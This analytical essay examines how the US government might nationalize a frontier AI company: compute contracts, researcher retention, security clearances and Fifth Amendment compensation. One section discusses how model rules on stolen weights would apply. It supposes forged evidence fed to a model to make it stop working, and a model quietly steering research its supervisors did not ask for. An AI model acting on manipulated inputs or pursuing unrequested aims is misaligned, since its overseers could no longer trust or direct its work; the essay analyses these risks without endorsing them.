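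Anthropic's computing suppliers are large companies with their own interests. *Meet the father of Claude*, by the investment firm InterCapital, describes agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's chips and, starting in 2027, about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's. Anthropic also rents SpaceX's Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Google is also a shareholder and a competitor. In November it bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, and the financing that Anthropic could request from it later fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, Zinner reports.

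The government could keep the compute most quickly by keeping these contracts. If the law allowed it, a state-appointed manager could pay the bills from the company's accounts and keep the machines running. Suppliers might still object, since commercial contracts often let one side leave if the other changes hands. SpaceX's notice period would give the government about three months to find a replacement. Buying new machines with that much capacity would take longer, because chip orders take months or years, according to jhallard. Existing data centers could switch to a new user within weeks if that user knew how to run them.

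If a supplier refused to cooperate, or the government wanted more compute, the government could issue an allocation order under the Defense Production Act, provided Congress had kept that power in force. The order would have to go to the cloud company, and officials would need to specify which machines they wanted, for how long, and which customers would lose them. Amazon's data centers also serve banks, hospitals and government agencies, so an order could cause failures that officials had not foreseen.

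Taking over the data center under the plant-seizure laws would be the last resort, because it would amount to a second emergency takeover, of a bigger company. The government would need the owner's technicians to keep the power, cooling and networks running, and it would become responsible for the data center's other customers.

Moving to government computers wouldn't avoid the problem. Anthropic's main suppliers use three different kinds of chips, and software tuned for one can run badly or not at all on another. The government might find enough machines to run a finished model for a few agencies, but finding enough to continue frontier training would be far harder.

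Some compute is abroad, where a US takeover order has no direct force. American cloud companies would probably follow Washington's instructions at their foreign data centers, and US export rules give the government influence over other owners who want more American chips. But a host government could order a data center to keep operating if it considered the takeover illegal or feared losing a service its hospitals relied on. A foreign court could also forbid anyone to delete the copies of the weights held there. Before announcing a takeover, officials would therefore want to know which foreign sites held the newest weights, and to have the company remove any weights that customers there didn't need.

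### What the models' own rules mean for a takeover

Once the government had the weights and the compute, it would want the model to work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers some situations that might follow. Claude should stop helping and become passive if it gets strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorization. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes are involved in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

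These rules don't mention nationalization, so how they apply would depend partly on how the takeover happened. If the government appointed a manager under a clear law, and the manager worked through Anthropic's normal procedures and was subject to court review, the takeover would look much like an ordinary change of leadership. Claude would then have little reason under the constitution to treat the manager as a thief. It might still refuse particular requests, since Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

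A disputed takeover would be much harder to classify. The president might say the order was lawful while Anthropic's founders called it theft. Courts could reverse each other within a day, as they did in the steel case. A model that followed the latest ruling might stop work one day and start again the next.

Claude would also have no reliable way to find out what had happened, because it depends largely on the text it receives, and the people who control its computers can choose that text. Officials could hide the dispute from it. An employee who opposed the takeover could give it forged evidence that its weights had been stolen, in the hope that it would stop working. If the government were relying on Claude to defend the network, the forgery could be a serious act of sabotage.

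OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules above those of the businesses and people who use the model. At least in the 2025 versions, it has no obvious equivalent to Claude's rule about stolen weights. A new controller who could change the top-level rules might therefore meet less resistance from an OpenAI model than from Claude, whether or not the takeover was lawful.

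In both cases, the rules describe behavior that the company has tried to train into the model, and training doesn't always work. Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover all of its specialized models, so a version built for government use might respond differently. A government that had the weights, enough compute and capable engineers could also retrain the model to accept its new controller, and Claude's rules against resisting retraining would make this easier if they worked. The model's trained behavior might delay an unlawful controller, but it couldn't replace a court order or good control of the encryption keys.

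## Would the staff stay, and could they be made to?

A government that had secured the weights and kept the data centers running would still need people who could make the next model. It couldn't legally force the company's researchers to do this work, but it could probably persuade many of them to stay for a while. The more of the research AI could already do, the less the government would need them.

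### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Researchers have no reliable recipe for training a frontier model. According to jhallard, they choose some of a training run's settings partly by guesswork, and bet large sums that trends from small test runs will hold in a big one. Sometimes an experiment works very well and nobody knows why. A new manager could read the settings file from a successful run without learning which settings mattered or which alternatives the team had already tried and dropped.

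A few people hold a large share of this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. jhallard thinks a handful of specialists can make the difference between a leading company and an average one, and that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Pay is only a rough measure of knowledge, especially in a bidding war. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it still hadn't rejoined the leading American companies. Members of a good team also know how to work with each other, and a rival can't gain that by hiring them one at a time.

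A government could keep 95% of a company's staff and still fail if the other 5% included the people who understood why the last training run worked.

### What the government can compel

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and bans "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. In 1911 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down an Alabama law that treated quitting a job after taking an advance on wages as evidence of fraud. Courts also generally refuse to order anyone to carry out an employment contract, so a researcher who broke one could still leave but might owe the company money.

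The Defense Production Act doesn't let the government force staff to stay, because its priority power excludes employment contracts. Its allocation power does cover "services", which Congress added in 1991, according to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. A government lawyer might argue that "services" includes a researcher's work, but that would be a stretch when the same sentence excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment would still apply.

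Military service is the main exception, because the courts don't count a draft as involuntary servitude. In 1950 Congress created a special draft for doctors and dentists, and it could in principle do the same for AI researchers. In May 1946, when railroad workers struck even though the government had seized the railroads, President Truman asked Congress for power to draft them into the army. The House agreed the same day, by 306 votes to 13, but the strike had already ended and the Senate rejected the bill. A drafted researcher would have to report for duty, but an officer would struggle to tell whether the researcher was really trying.

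The government has more power over an organized walkout than over people who resign one by one. After it seized the coal mines in 1946, the courts fined the miners' union heavily for striking. Federal employees cannot legally strike, but they can resign. Firing or fining researchers wouldn't get a model trained.

Secrecy would be easier to enforce than continued employment. Employees' confidentiality agreements and trade secret law would still bind them after they left, and a state-appointed manager could sue on the company's behalf. The government could also classify research done under its control, which would make leaking it a crime. It would have more trouble classifying what employees had learned while the company was private. Congress solved that problem for nuclear weapons by restricting certain information no matter who produces it, but it has passed no such law for AI.

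Keeping former staff away from rivals would be harder, because California voids almost all agreements not to work for a competitor. Under federal trade secret law, a judge can forbid a researcher to use a particular method in a new job, but can't block the job merely because of what the researcher knows. Congress could override both rules. The government already has more control over work for foreign rivals. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a license, and it might try a similar rule for AI. Even a perfect ban would only keep rivals from gaining the researcher's help, and wouldn't restore that help to the seized company.

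### What it could offer instead

If the researchers became ordinary civil servants, most would take a very large pay cut. The main federal pay scale is capped at just under $200,000 a year, and even the exceptions for critical jobs allow far less than frontier AI companies pay.

The simplest option would be to leave the staff employed by the company, at the same salaries, under a state-appointed manager. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept their employees this way. If the government wanted to move the research elsewhere, it could hire a contractor to employ the staff. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory for the government from 1943, so most of the laboratory's civilian scientists worked for the university, not the army. Today's contracting rules limit how much of each employee's pay a contractor can bill to the government, usually to well under $1 million a year, but agencies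 can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

Congress might object to paying AI researchers millions of dollars in public money. In 2015, after the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had allowed large raises for their chief executives, Congress capped the executives' pay at $600,000.

Shares make up much of a researcher's pay, and a takeover could make them worthless or impossible to sell. The government could guarantee a minimum price for employees' shares and add bonuses earned month by month. Even extravagant pay would be affordable compared with the compute. Paying 500 key people $10 million each to stay for six months would cost $5 billion, which is what Anthropic pays SpaceX for four months' use of its data centers.

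Money would still not persuade some of the most important people to stay. jhallard says that a surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that they tend to care more about the mission, their standing and interesting problems. Anthropic exists because senior OpenAI employees left over safety. People like this might ask for written limits on military use, protection for safety research, or a date when the takeover would end. A government that had seized the company to remove its limits on military use could hardly agree to new ones.

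### The argument that coercion defeats itself

The fullest case against forcing an AI company to cooperate comes from jhallard, who imagines a dispute based on the Pentagon's real one with Anthropic. In this scenario, the government first wins access to an existing model without the company's usage limits. The model soon falls behind its competitors, so the government demands the newest one, finds that it refuses some military requests, and eventually forces the company to retrain it.

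The retraining takes twice as long as it should. People stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, though nobody goes on strike. Within a month, three or four crucial people leave, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Reorganizing to cover the gaps slows even the teams that had nothing to do with the government. Investors become nervous, and a government rescue brings security clearances and more oversight. As the shares fall, the people who had stayed for the money leave too. Customers gradually leave, so the company loses the usage data that helped improve the next model, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

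The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the Fable 5 order were mild tests of parts of this. Judging by METR's assessment and the November share sales, neither left the company short of money or stopped its research. But Anthropic's leaders had refused the Pentagon's demand, so the staff never had to carry it out. Having an outside opponent may even have united them, whereas a takeover would put that opponent in charge.

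The claim about departures is more convincing. Alignment researchers would have strong reasons to object to removing a model's safeguards, and many could afford to leave. If the government had acted because it feared losing control of a model, these are the people it would most want to keep. They might also be the most willing to stay, if they believed the government meant to make the model safe.

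Whether the company then loses its lead depends on what happens to its competitors. The leading American companies overtake each other within weeks, so one that stalled for two months could fall behind. If the government had taken over or frozen all of them, the lead could pass only to a foreign company. jhallard estimated that the Chinese companies were about seven months behind in early 2026. A two-month stall would use up less than a third of a lead that size, unless Chinese progress sped up. A government that had seized a dangerous model to keep it from spreading might accept falling behind for a while.

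The dispute also unfolds over months, which leaves time for resentment to build. In an emergency takeover, some researchers might put off leaving because it seemed irresponsible to walk away from a dangerous model. That goodwill might well last for weeks. But staff might also decide quickly to leave, since it once took a single weekend for almost everyone at a frontier AI company to threaten to do so.

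### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday, employees were circulating a letter in which they demanded that the board resign and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Tech Monitor (2023) reported 505 signatures from a staff of 700. The signatories included the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that the count had passed 700 by that evening, and gave the total staff as 770. By the end of the day it had reached 747, or 97% of the company, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023).

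The board had already installed another chief executive, Emmett Shear, and at first it held firm. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats.

Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and nobody found out how many of the signatories would have left. The staff also had other places to work. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes the letter's claim that Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee, and Salesforce's chief executive was courting them too. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale at risk, so they had financial as well as personal reasons to want Altman back.

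The staff might find it harder to leave together after a takeover, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google all do business with the government and might not want to hire a seized company's whole research team during a national emergency. A letter from staff also wouldn't make a president resign. But the staff wouldn't need 97% of the company to threaten to leave if the right 20 people did.

OpenAI's board made its position worse by barely explaining why it had fired Altman. A government could tell the staff on the first day what it was afraid of and how long it planned to stay, and it could keep the chief executive they trusted. The fictional government in *AI 2027* ends up keeping the chief executive, and the events at OpenAI make that part of the story believable.

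### Foreign staff and security clearances

Many of the researchers a government would want to keep are not American. In Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, the economist Tyler Cowen calls foreigners "a significant share" of the leading companies' best workers, but gives no figure. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 37% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Where someone earned their first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since people who come to study often stay and naturalize.

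The deemed-export rule, which applies even inside the United States, normally exempts permanent residents. For other foreign staff, whether the company needs a license depends on their country, so it might be free to share a file with a British researcher but need a license to share it with a Chinese one. The June order on Fable 5, described in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026), made no distinction between countries. A similar order on the first day of a takeover would shut out many of the people the government needed.

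Moving the research onto classified systems would cause a similar problem, because normally only US citizens can get a security clearance. Clearances are also slow. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors' employees wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. For both, officials spend more time deciding on a case than investigating it. If research were moving at twice its earlier pace, it would make as much progress in 243 days as it used to make in about 16 months.

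The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that about 80% of workers can start after partial checks, without waiting for the final decision. That figure covers all kinds of government jobs, and only about half of the agencies supplied data, so it may be a poor guide to access to the most sensitive AI research. People who already have a clearance can move between jobs within the Pentagon in about two days. A government that expected trouble could therefore clear a company's key American staff in advance. If it waited for the crisis, their applications would join a backlog of investigations that grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer.

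The Manhattan Project bent its security rules to keep scientists it needed. Enrico Fermi led the work on the first nuclear reactor while he was still an Italian citizen, and for most of 1942 the United States classed him as an enemy alien. In July 1943 the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer despite the doubts of security officers. The project built the bomb, but it also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who passed the design to the Soviet Union.

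Visas would give the government another way to press staff to stay. Someone on a common work visa who quits usually has 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country, so foreign staff may be both the easiest to keep in their jobs and the first that security rules exclude. jhallard warns that threatening their right to work could do more damage than seizing data centers. Some would leave the country and take their knowledge with them. For the first month it might be better to keep the research unclassified and restrict only new and especially sensitive files, since researchers barred from documents they wrote last week would still remember what was in them.

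### When AI does most of the research

The staff's bargaining power may not last. jhallard concedes that a company dependent on 200 irreplaceable researchers would fall apart under government pressure. But he says one with 15 executives and largely automated research looks more like an ordinary defense contractor. A government could wait for that to happen, and the companies are already hurrying to automate their research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as making AI that improves itself the core of its business plan.

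*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best recent measure of how far this has gone. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the outcome. Everyone had 40 hours on one advanced chip. *TasteVal* compares the computing time that a model and the best human on each problem needed to reach the same score.

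Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best humans (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a result that took an expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. An average run cost $282, while a human's cost $9,123, most of it salary. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

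If these results carried over to a frontier company, a government could lose many of the people who design its daily experiments without losing much speed. But the tasks were small and had clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a fundamentally new idea, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this may mostly reflect the limits of working with a single chip for 40 hours.

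A bigger gap in the evidence is that *TasteVal* did not have experts or models choose which problem to work on, and other studies suggest that models are weaker at this. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers had already compared. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance and the company's estimate of 77% for another human. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research based on the literature available in 2025. The proposals matched the broad directions that scientists took in 2026 but were far off on specific methods. This test is harsh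 because a model with a better idea than anyone published would also score badly.

Automation should also make a company's knowledge easier to seize. In *TasteVal*, the model had to describe every experiment in words and received a written report on each one. A company whose AI agents worked this way would have a record of what they had tried and why, including failures that human researchers might never write down. The new managers could search this record themselves or have a model do it.

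Government managers who replaced staff with models would depend on the models, which can also refuse to work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn could treat that as missing data, but a government manager might have to retrain the model, which would still require skilled people. A company may also depend on a model it doesn't control. According to jhallard, staff at xAI used Claude to write code until Anthropic cut them off.

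A model's mistakes may be harder to notice than its refusals. The strongest human experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much their results varied by chance, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. Its supervisors would have to catch such errors across thousands of experiments, and notice if a model was steering the research toward something they hadn't asked for. A government taking over a highly automated company might need only a few dozen of its researchers, but they would have to be people who could tell when the models were wrong.

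## What would the owners have to be paid?

If the US government took ownership of a frontier AI company, it would normally owe the owners the company's market value on the day of the takeover, which could be more than a trillion dollars. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government acquires private property for public use, which is called a taking. But the government can also control a company in ways that courts may not count as a taking, which could cost it much less.

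### How an owner gets paid

Market value is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts ignore an owner's speculative plans when determining it, and they rarely question whether a taking serves the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). A company would therefore be very unlikely to persuade a judge that national security isn't a public use.

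The government can ask a federal court to condemn the property. If it wants land, a law quoted by the Justice Department lets it deposit its own estimate of the price and become the owner at once, and the court sets the final price later. This would help with a data center but not with shares or model weights. If the government takes property without going to court first, the owner has to sue for payment. Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides without a jury. That court can award money but generally can't order the government to give a company back.

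A company would have trouble seeking both compensation and an injunction. The Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while the owner has another suit pending over the same facts. The two suits would also rest on opposite arguments. To get an injunction, the company must prove that officials acted illegally, while a claim for compensation generally assumes that they had authority to take the property. In the steel seizure case, the Supreme Court noted doubts about whether owners could recover money for an unauthorized seizure. If the president acted without any legal authority, the government might have to return the company but owe nothing for the time it held it.

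The government can take possession of property years before it pays. According to a 1945 Supreme Court opinion, the government asked a court in June 1942 for temporary use of warehouse space that General Motors leased, and the judge granted immediate possession the same day. The two sides were still arguing about the rent in 1945. Owners get interest for the delay, under a rule quoted by FindLaw. At 4% interest, each year's delay in paying $1.2 trillion would add $48 billion.

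The payment would also depend on the date used to value the company. In a 1984 case about forest land, a trial to set the price began in March 1979, but the government didn't pay until March 1982. The Supreme Court decided that the taking had happened on the day of payment and that the owner could ask for a newer valuation. In an emergency takeover, the date would probably be the day officials took possession, so the owners would get nothing extra if the company's models improved sharply again a week later.

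### Where the money would come from

The Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that Congress created in 1956, pays final court judgments against the government and many settlements. It has no fixed limit, and Congress doesn't have to vote on each judgment. Until the 1950s Congress usually did vote on each one, and it refused to pay only 15 in 70 years, according to a 1933 study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements*. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed health insurers about $12 billion that Congress had declined to appropriate, and that the insurers could sue for it.

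So a president could take over a company without any money from Congress and leave the Treasury to pay the owners. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund* argues that Congress never meant the fund to pay for major executive decisions. The fund also can't pay an award if another source of money exists for it, even if that source is too small, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Judgment Fund*. If Congress set aside $50 billion for a takeover and a court later awarded $1.2 trillion, the owners might have to ask Congress for the rest.

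Officials have much less freedom to promise money in advance. The Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit funds that Congress hasn't appropriated. Without new legislation, the Treasury secretary couldn't give employees an open-ended guarantee of their share price, or promise to cover whatever a cloud company lost.

A friendly settlement might get around this, because the Judgment Fund can pay to settle a lawsuit if it could have paid a judgment in the same case. The Trump administration tested the limits of such payments in May 2026. It announced a $1.8 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" for people who said the government had prosecuted them for political reasons, which caused bipartisan outrage, according to the Center for Law and Public Trust's *Patching Up “America’s Deepest Pocket”*. By June 12 a federal judge had extended a block on the money, according to the Associated Press's *Judge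 extends block on Trump's $1.8 billion 'Anti-Weaponization Fund'* (2026), and by the end of the month Techdirt's *The Insurrection Payout Fund Is Dead* (2026) had declared the fund dead. A settlement with an AI company's owners could be hundreds of times larger. Congress could respond by capping payments from the Judgment Fund, an option raised in The Washington Post's *What Congress can and can’t do* (2026).

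### What the owners own

Shares are the simplest case because they are property and often have a daily price. The law professor Ilya Somin argued in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that Senator Sanders's plan to make AI companies hand over half their stock would be an unconstitutional taking. The Cato Institute (2026) added that calling the transfer a tax wouldn't solve the problem. Sanders's defenders could reply that courts almost never treat a tax as a taking, but this tax would be paid with half of a particular company instead of a sum of money.

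A conservatorship leaves the shares with their owners, which weakens a claim for compensation. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected takings claims by shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, partly because both companies had long operated under laws that let a regulator take control. Investors in AI companies never accepted that risk of a regulator taking control, so they would have a stronger case.

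If the government took a data center, it would have to pay the owner, but it might owe nothing to an AI company that rented computers there. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, so Omnia got nothing. If officials moved chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon to a government project, they could make the same argument against paying Anthropic.

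Model weights are harder to classify. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) explains that companies rely mainly on trade secret law, because weights probably lack the human authorship that copyright requires and patents protect only some AI inventions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides during a period when the law promised confidentiality, so using that data to approve competitors' products would be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted when the law made no such promise.

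An AI company could make a similar argument if the government obtained its records under the DPA's confidentiality rules and then passed them to a rival. It is less clear what the government would owe if it copied the weights and kept them secret, because the company would still have the weights and could keep selling access. Courts base compensation on what the owner lost, so the amount might be closer to a license fee than to the value of the company, even if the government gained a great deal.

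Patents and copyrights have their own rule, 28 U.S.C. 1498. The government, or a contractor it authorizes, can use a patented invention or copyrighted code without permission. The owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but can't stop the use. This could make it easier for the government to run a company's software on government machines. But the statute doesn't cover trade secrets, and it wouldn't require anyone to hand over code the government didn't already have.

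What the government acquired would also determine who got paid. If it bought the shares, the money would go to shareholders, but if it took the weights and other assets, it would pay the company, which would still have its debts and leases. At Anthropic, landlords and lenders could take much of that payment before shareholders received any.

### Temporary possession

The best guide to compensation for a temporary takeover is the case of the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, which the Army took over in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes. The Army kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who ran the company stayed on as operating manager. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its regular customers. The Army returned the plant in March 1946. A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the building and machinery beyond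 ordinary wear and tear.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court approved both sums but decided, five to four, that they weren't enough. The government also had to pay for the temporary loss of the laundry's customers, if the company could prove they had a value that a buyer would pay for. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used the customers. The majority thought this was irrelevant, because the government had left the company no practical way to keep them. The Court sent the case back for another valuation more than six years after the Army had moved in.

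An AI company could make the same claim if the government shut down its public service and used its computers for something else. It would have a harder time getting compensation for researchers who left, because a company doesn't own its staff and courts usually refuse to award compensation for indirect losses. *Kimball* also doesn't settle who would own a better model that the government trained during the possession.

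The government may also owe for losses it causes while running the company. It seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a national strike, and made one operator, Pewee Coal, pay higher wages. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc* (1951) that the seizure was a taking, and upheld an award for only the part of the operating loss that government control had caused. Fortune reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. If the government ran OpenAI for a year, it would probably argue that most of that loss would have happened anyway.

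### When a stop order counts as a taking

A stop order is less likely to require compensation, because the government doesn't acquire anything. Courts look at how much value the owner lost, whether the order upset reasonable expectations the owner had relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took. An order that destroys all economic use of land normally counts as a taking. Judges have disagreed about whether that rule also covers trade secrets.

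The closest precedent favors the government. In 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close, to free their workers and machinery for mines producing metals needed for the war. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners, because the government had never taken possession of the mines or used them. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have had a weak claim over the 18 days when it couldn't offer Fable 5. *TakeTok* describes a bolder claim, which TikTok's owner made in 2024 when Congress told it to sell the app or have it banned. The D.C. Circuit rejected that claim too, partly because a company that can still sell its business hasn't lost everything.

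In an emergency, the government can sometimes deliberately destroy property without having to pay for it. When Japanese forces were approaching Manila in 1941, the US Army blew up oil terminals to keep them out of enemy hands, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the government owed nothing for them. Officials who deleted a company's weights because thieves were about to copy them might rely on that case. Their argument would be much weaker if they kept a copy and used it.

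### An illustrative valuation

Suppose a company trades at $800 billion before rumors of a breakthrough and at $1.2 trillion after the news comes out, while its founders think it is worth $5 trillion. These figures are invented to show how the rules differ. The table also estimates rent for a one-year possession, assuming an 8% return on each value.

| Valuation rule | Price of the company | Rent for one year at 8% |
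|---|---|---|
| Price before the rumors | $800 billion | $64 billion |
| Market price on the day of taking | $1.2 trillion | $96 billion |
| The same, minus $150 billion that investors added because they expected emergency government demand | $1.05 trillion | $84 billion |
| Market price plus a 25% premium for control | $1.5 trillion | $120 billion |
| Founders' estimate | $5 trillion | $400 billion |

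A court would most likely start from $1.2 trillion. It could use the earlier $800 billion price if the government's own plans had caused the whole rise, but that reasoning wouldn't cover a rise caused by a breakthrough by the company's researchers. The owners could ask for a premium, because someone who buys a whole company usually pays more per share than someone who buys a few shares. They would have a hard time getting $5 trillion. In *Kimball* the Supreme Court refused to award compensation for value that existed only for a particular owner, and in 1950 it awarded a black pepper trader only the wartime ceiling price, with nothing for the chance to sell at a higher price later.

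Investors might agree with the founders about how much the company could be worth and still price it lower, because they allow for worse outcomes. Suppose they see a 20% chance that the founders are right and the company is worth $5 trillion, a 50% chance that new rules leave it worth $400 billion, and a 30% chance that it fails or causes a disaster and becomes worthless. The first possibility adds $1 trillion to the price, the second $200 billion and the third nothing, for a total of $1.2 trillion.

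The 8% return is an assumption, but it is close to what the Kimball laundry had been earning on its physical property, which was about 6% a year by the company's own valuation or 9% by the government's. At 8%, even a 55-day possession, the time between Truman's steel order and the Supreme Court's ruling, would cost about $14 billion in rent. Compensation for lost customers could be much larger.

Real valuations have moved quickly. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* described Anthropic as a $380 billion company. A few months later, *Wind of change*, by the newsletter writer betterthanrandom, put the cost of half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at more than $1 trillion and warned that borrowing so much would raise interest rates on government debt. In fiscal 2025 the federal government spent about $7 trillion and borrowed about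 $1.8 trillion of it. A payment of $1.2 trillion would equal about a sixth of that spending, and $5 trillion would equal nearly all of a year's federal revenue. A year's rent of $96 billion is closer to the cost of a large federal program, so the government would have a strong financial reason to call the takeover temporary.

### Why a breakthrough makes the price hard to define

The same breakthrough can raise a company's expected profits, the risk of catastrophe and the odds of strict regulation. A share price combines all three, and a court might have to separate them. Even if the owners and the government agreed about the technology, they could disagree about how to treat regulation when valuing the company. In the example, if the judge decided that the government would certainly have restricted the models, the company would be worth $400 billion. If the judge instead told the valuers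 to ignore any chance of regulation, the odds of the founders being right would rise from 20% to 40%, and the company would be worth $2 trillion.

A share price also leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a breakthrough doubled the chance of disaster from 5% to 10%, that alone would lower the price by only about 5%. A modest rise in expected profits could outweigh that drop, and the government would then have to pay more for the company because of a model that had made everyone else less safe. The government could argue that nobody has a right to run a model that endangers the public, so the profits from doing so aren't the owners' property. Courts accept a version of this argument when the owner's plans were already illegal, but no existing law clearly forbids running a dangerous model inside a company.

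It would also be hard to separate the value created by the government's own need from the rest of the company's price. In the 1940s the government requisitioned a tugboat after its wartime demand had pushed up the price of tugs, and the Supreme Court ruled that the owner couldn't benefit from that increase. Investors might similarly bid up an AI company's shares in the hope that Washington would pay almost anything for its newest model. But the government is also an ordinary customer, and there is no market data on how much of a share price depends on routine contracts and how much on an emergency.

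Government action can also lower the price. If officials banned a company's best model on Friday and bought the company on Monday, its shares might have lost a third of their value by then. Courts try to ignore price changes caused by the taking, but the government would argue the ban was a separate safety measure. The owners would have to show that officials were already planning the takeover when they banned the model.

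Judges can depart from market value if it is too hard to determine or would be plainly unfair to the owner or the public. The Supreme Court repeated that rule in June 2026 in *Pung v. Isabella County*. A Michigan county had sold a family's home, assessed at $194,400, for $76,008 over an unpaid tax bill of about $2,200. The justices ruled that the starting point for compensation was the auction price, not the market value. They relied on the long history of tax sales, so the case gives the government only limited support for paying less than market value in a nationalization. Market value remains the default when the government takes property for its own use.

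The government could instead pay part of the price at once and the rest according to how the company performed. In a 1974 case about bankrupt railroads, the Supreme Court allowed for compensation in forms other than cash. But after a takeover the government would largely control the company's profits. If it shut down the best model for safety reasons, the later payments could shrink to nothing, and the owners would probably sue over that too. Congress could also send valuation disputes to arbitrators first, an arrangement the Court accepted in *Monsanto*.

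### The AIG shareholders' suit

The government pays least when a company needs rescuing, as shareholders of the insurer American International Group (AIG) found during the 2008 financial crisis. Over a weekend in September, AIG's estimate of the cash it urgently needed rose from under $20 billion to more than $75 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered an $85 billion loan in return for interest, fees, 79.9% of the company's equity and a new chief executive. All but one of AIG's directors thought this was better than bankruptcy, and the board accepted on September 16.

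AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees, and the government made at least $17.6 billion by selling its shares. Starr International, a large shareholder run by a former AIG chief executive, sued for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other investors. The Court of Federal Claims decided in 2015 that the law had not allowed the government to demand equity for the loan. But it awarded no damages, because without the loan the shares would have been worth nothing.

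The Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017) threw out even that partial victory. AIG had issued new shares to the government, which diluted everyone else's stake without taking any existing share from its owner. Any claim over the deal therefore belonged to AIG, and AIG's board had declined to sue. The appeals court never decided whether the equity demand was legal. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2018, nine and a half years after the rescue, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

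Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* objected that this would let the government unlawfully strip shareholders of ownership and control as long as it didn't seize their shares. The objection would be particularly serious if the government had replaced an AI company's directors, because the new directors would decide whether the company sued the government. A takeover law could prevent this by giving shareholders their own right to claim payment.

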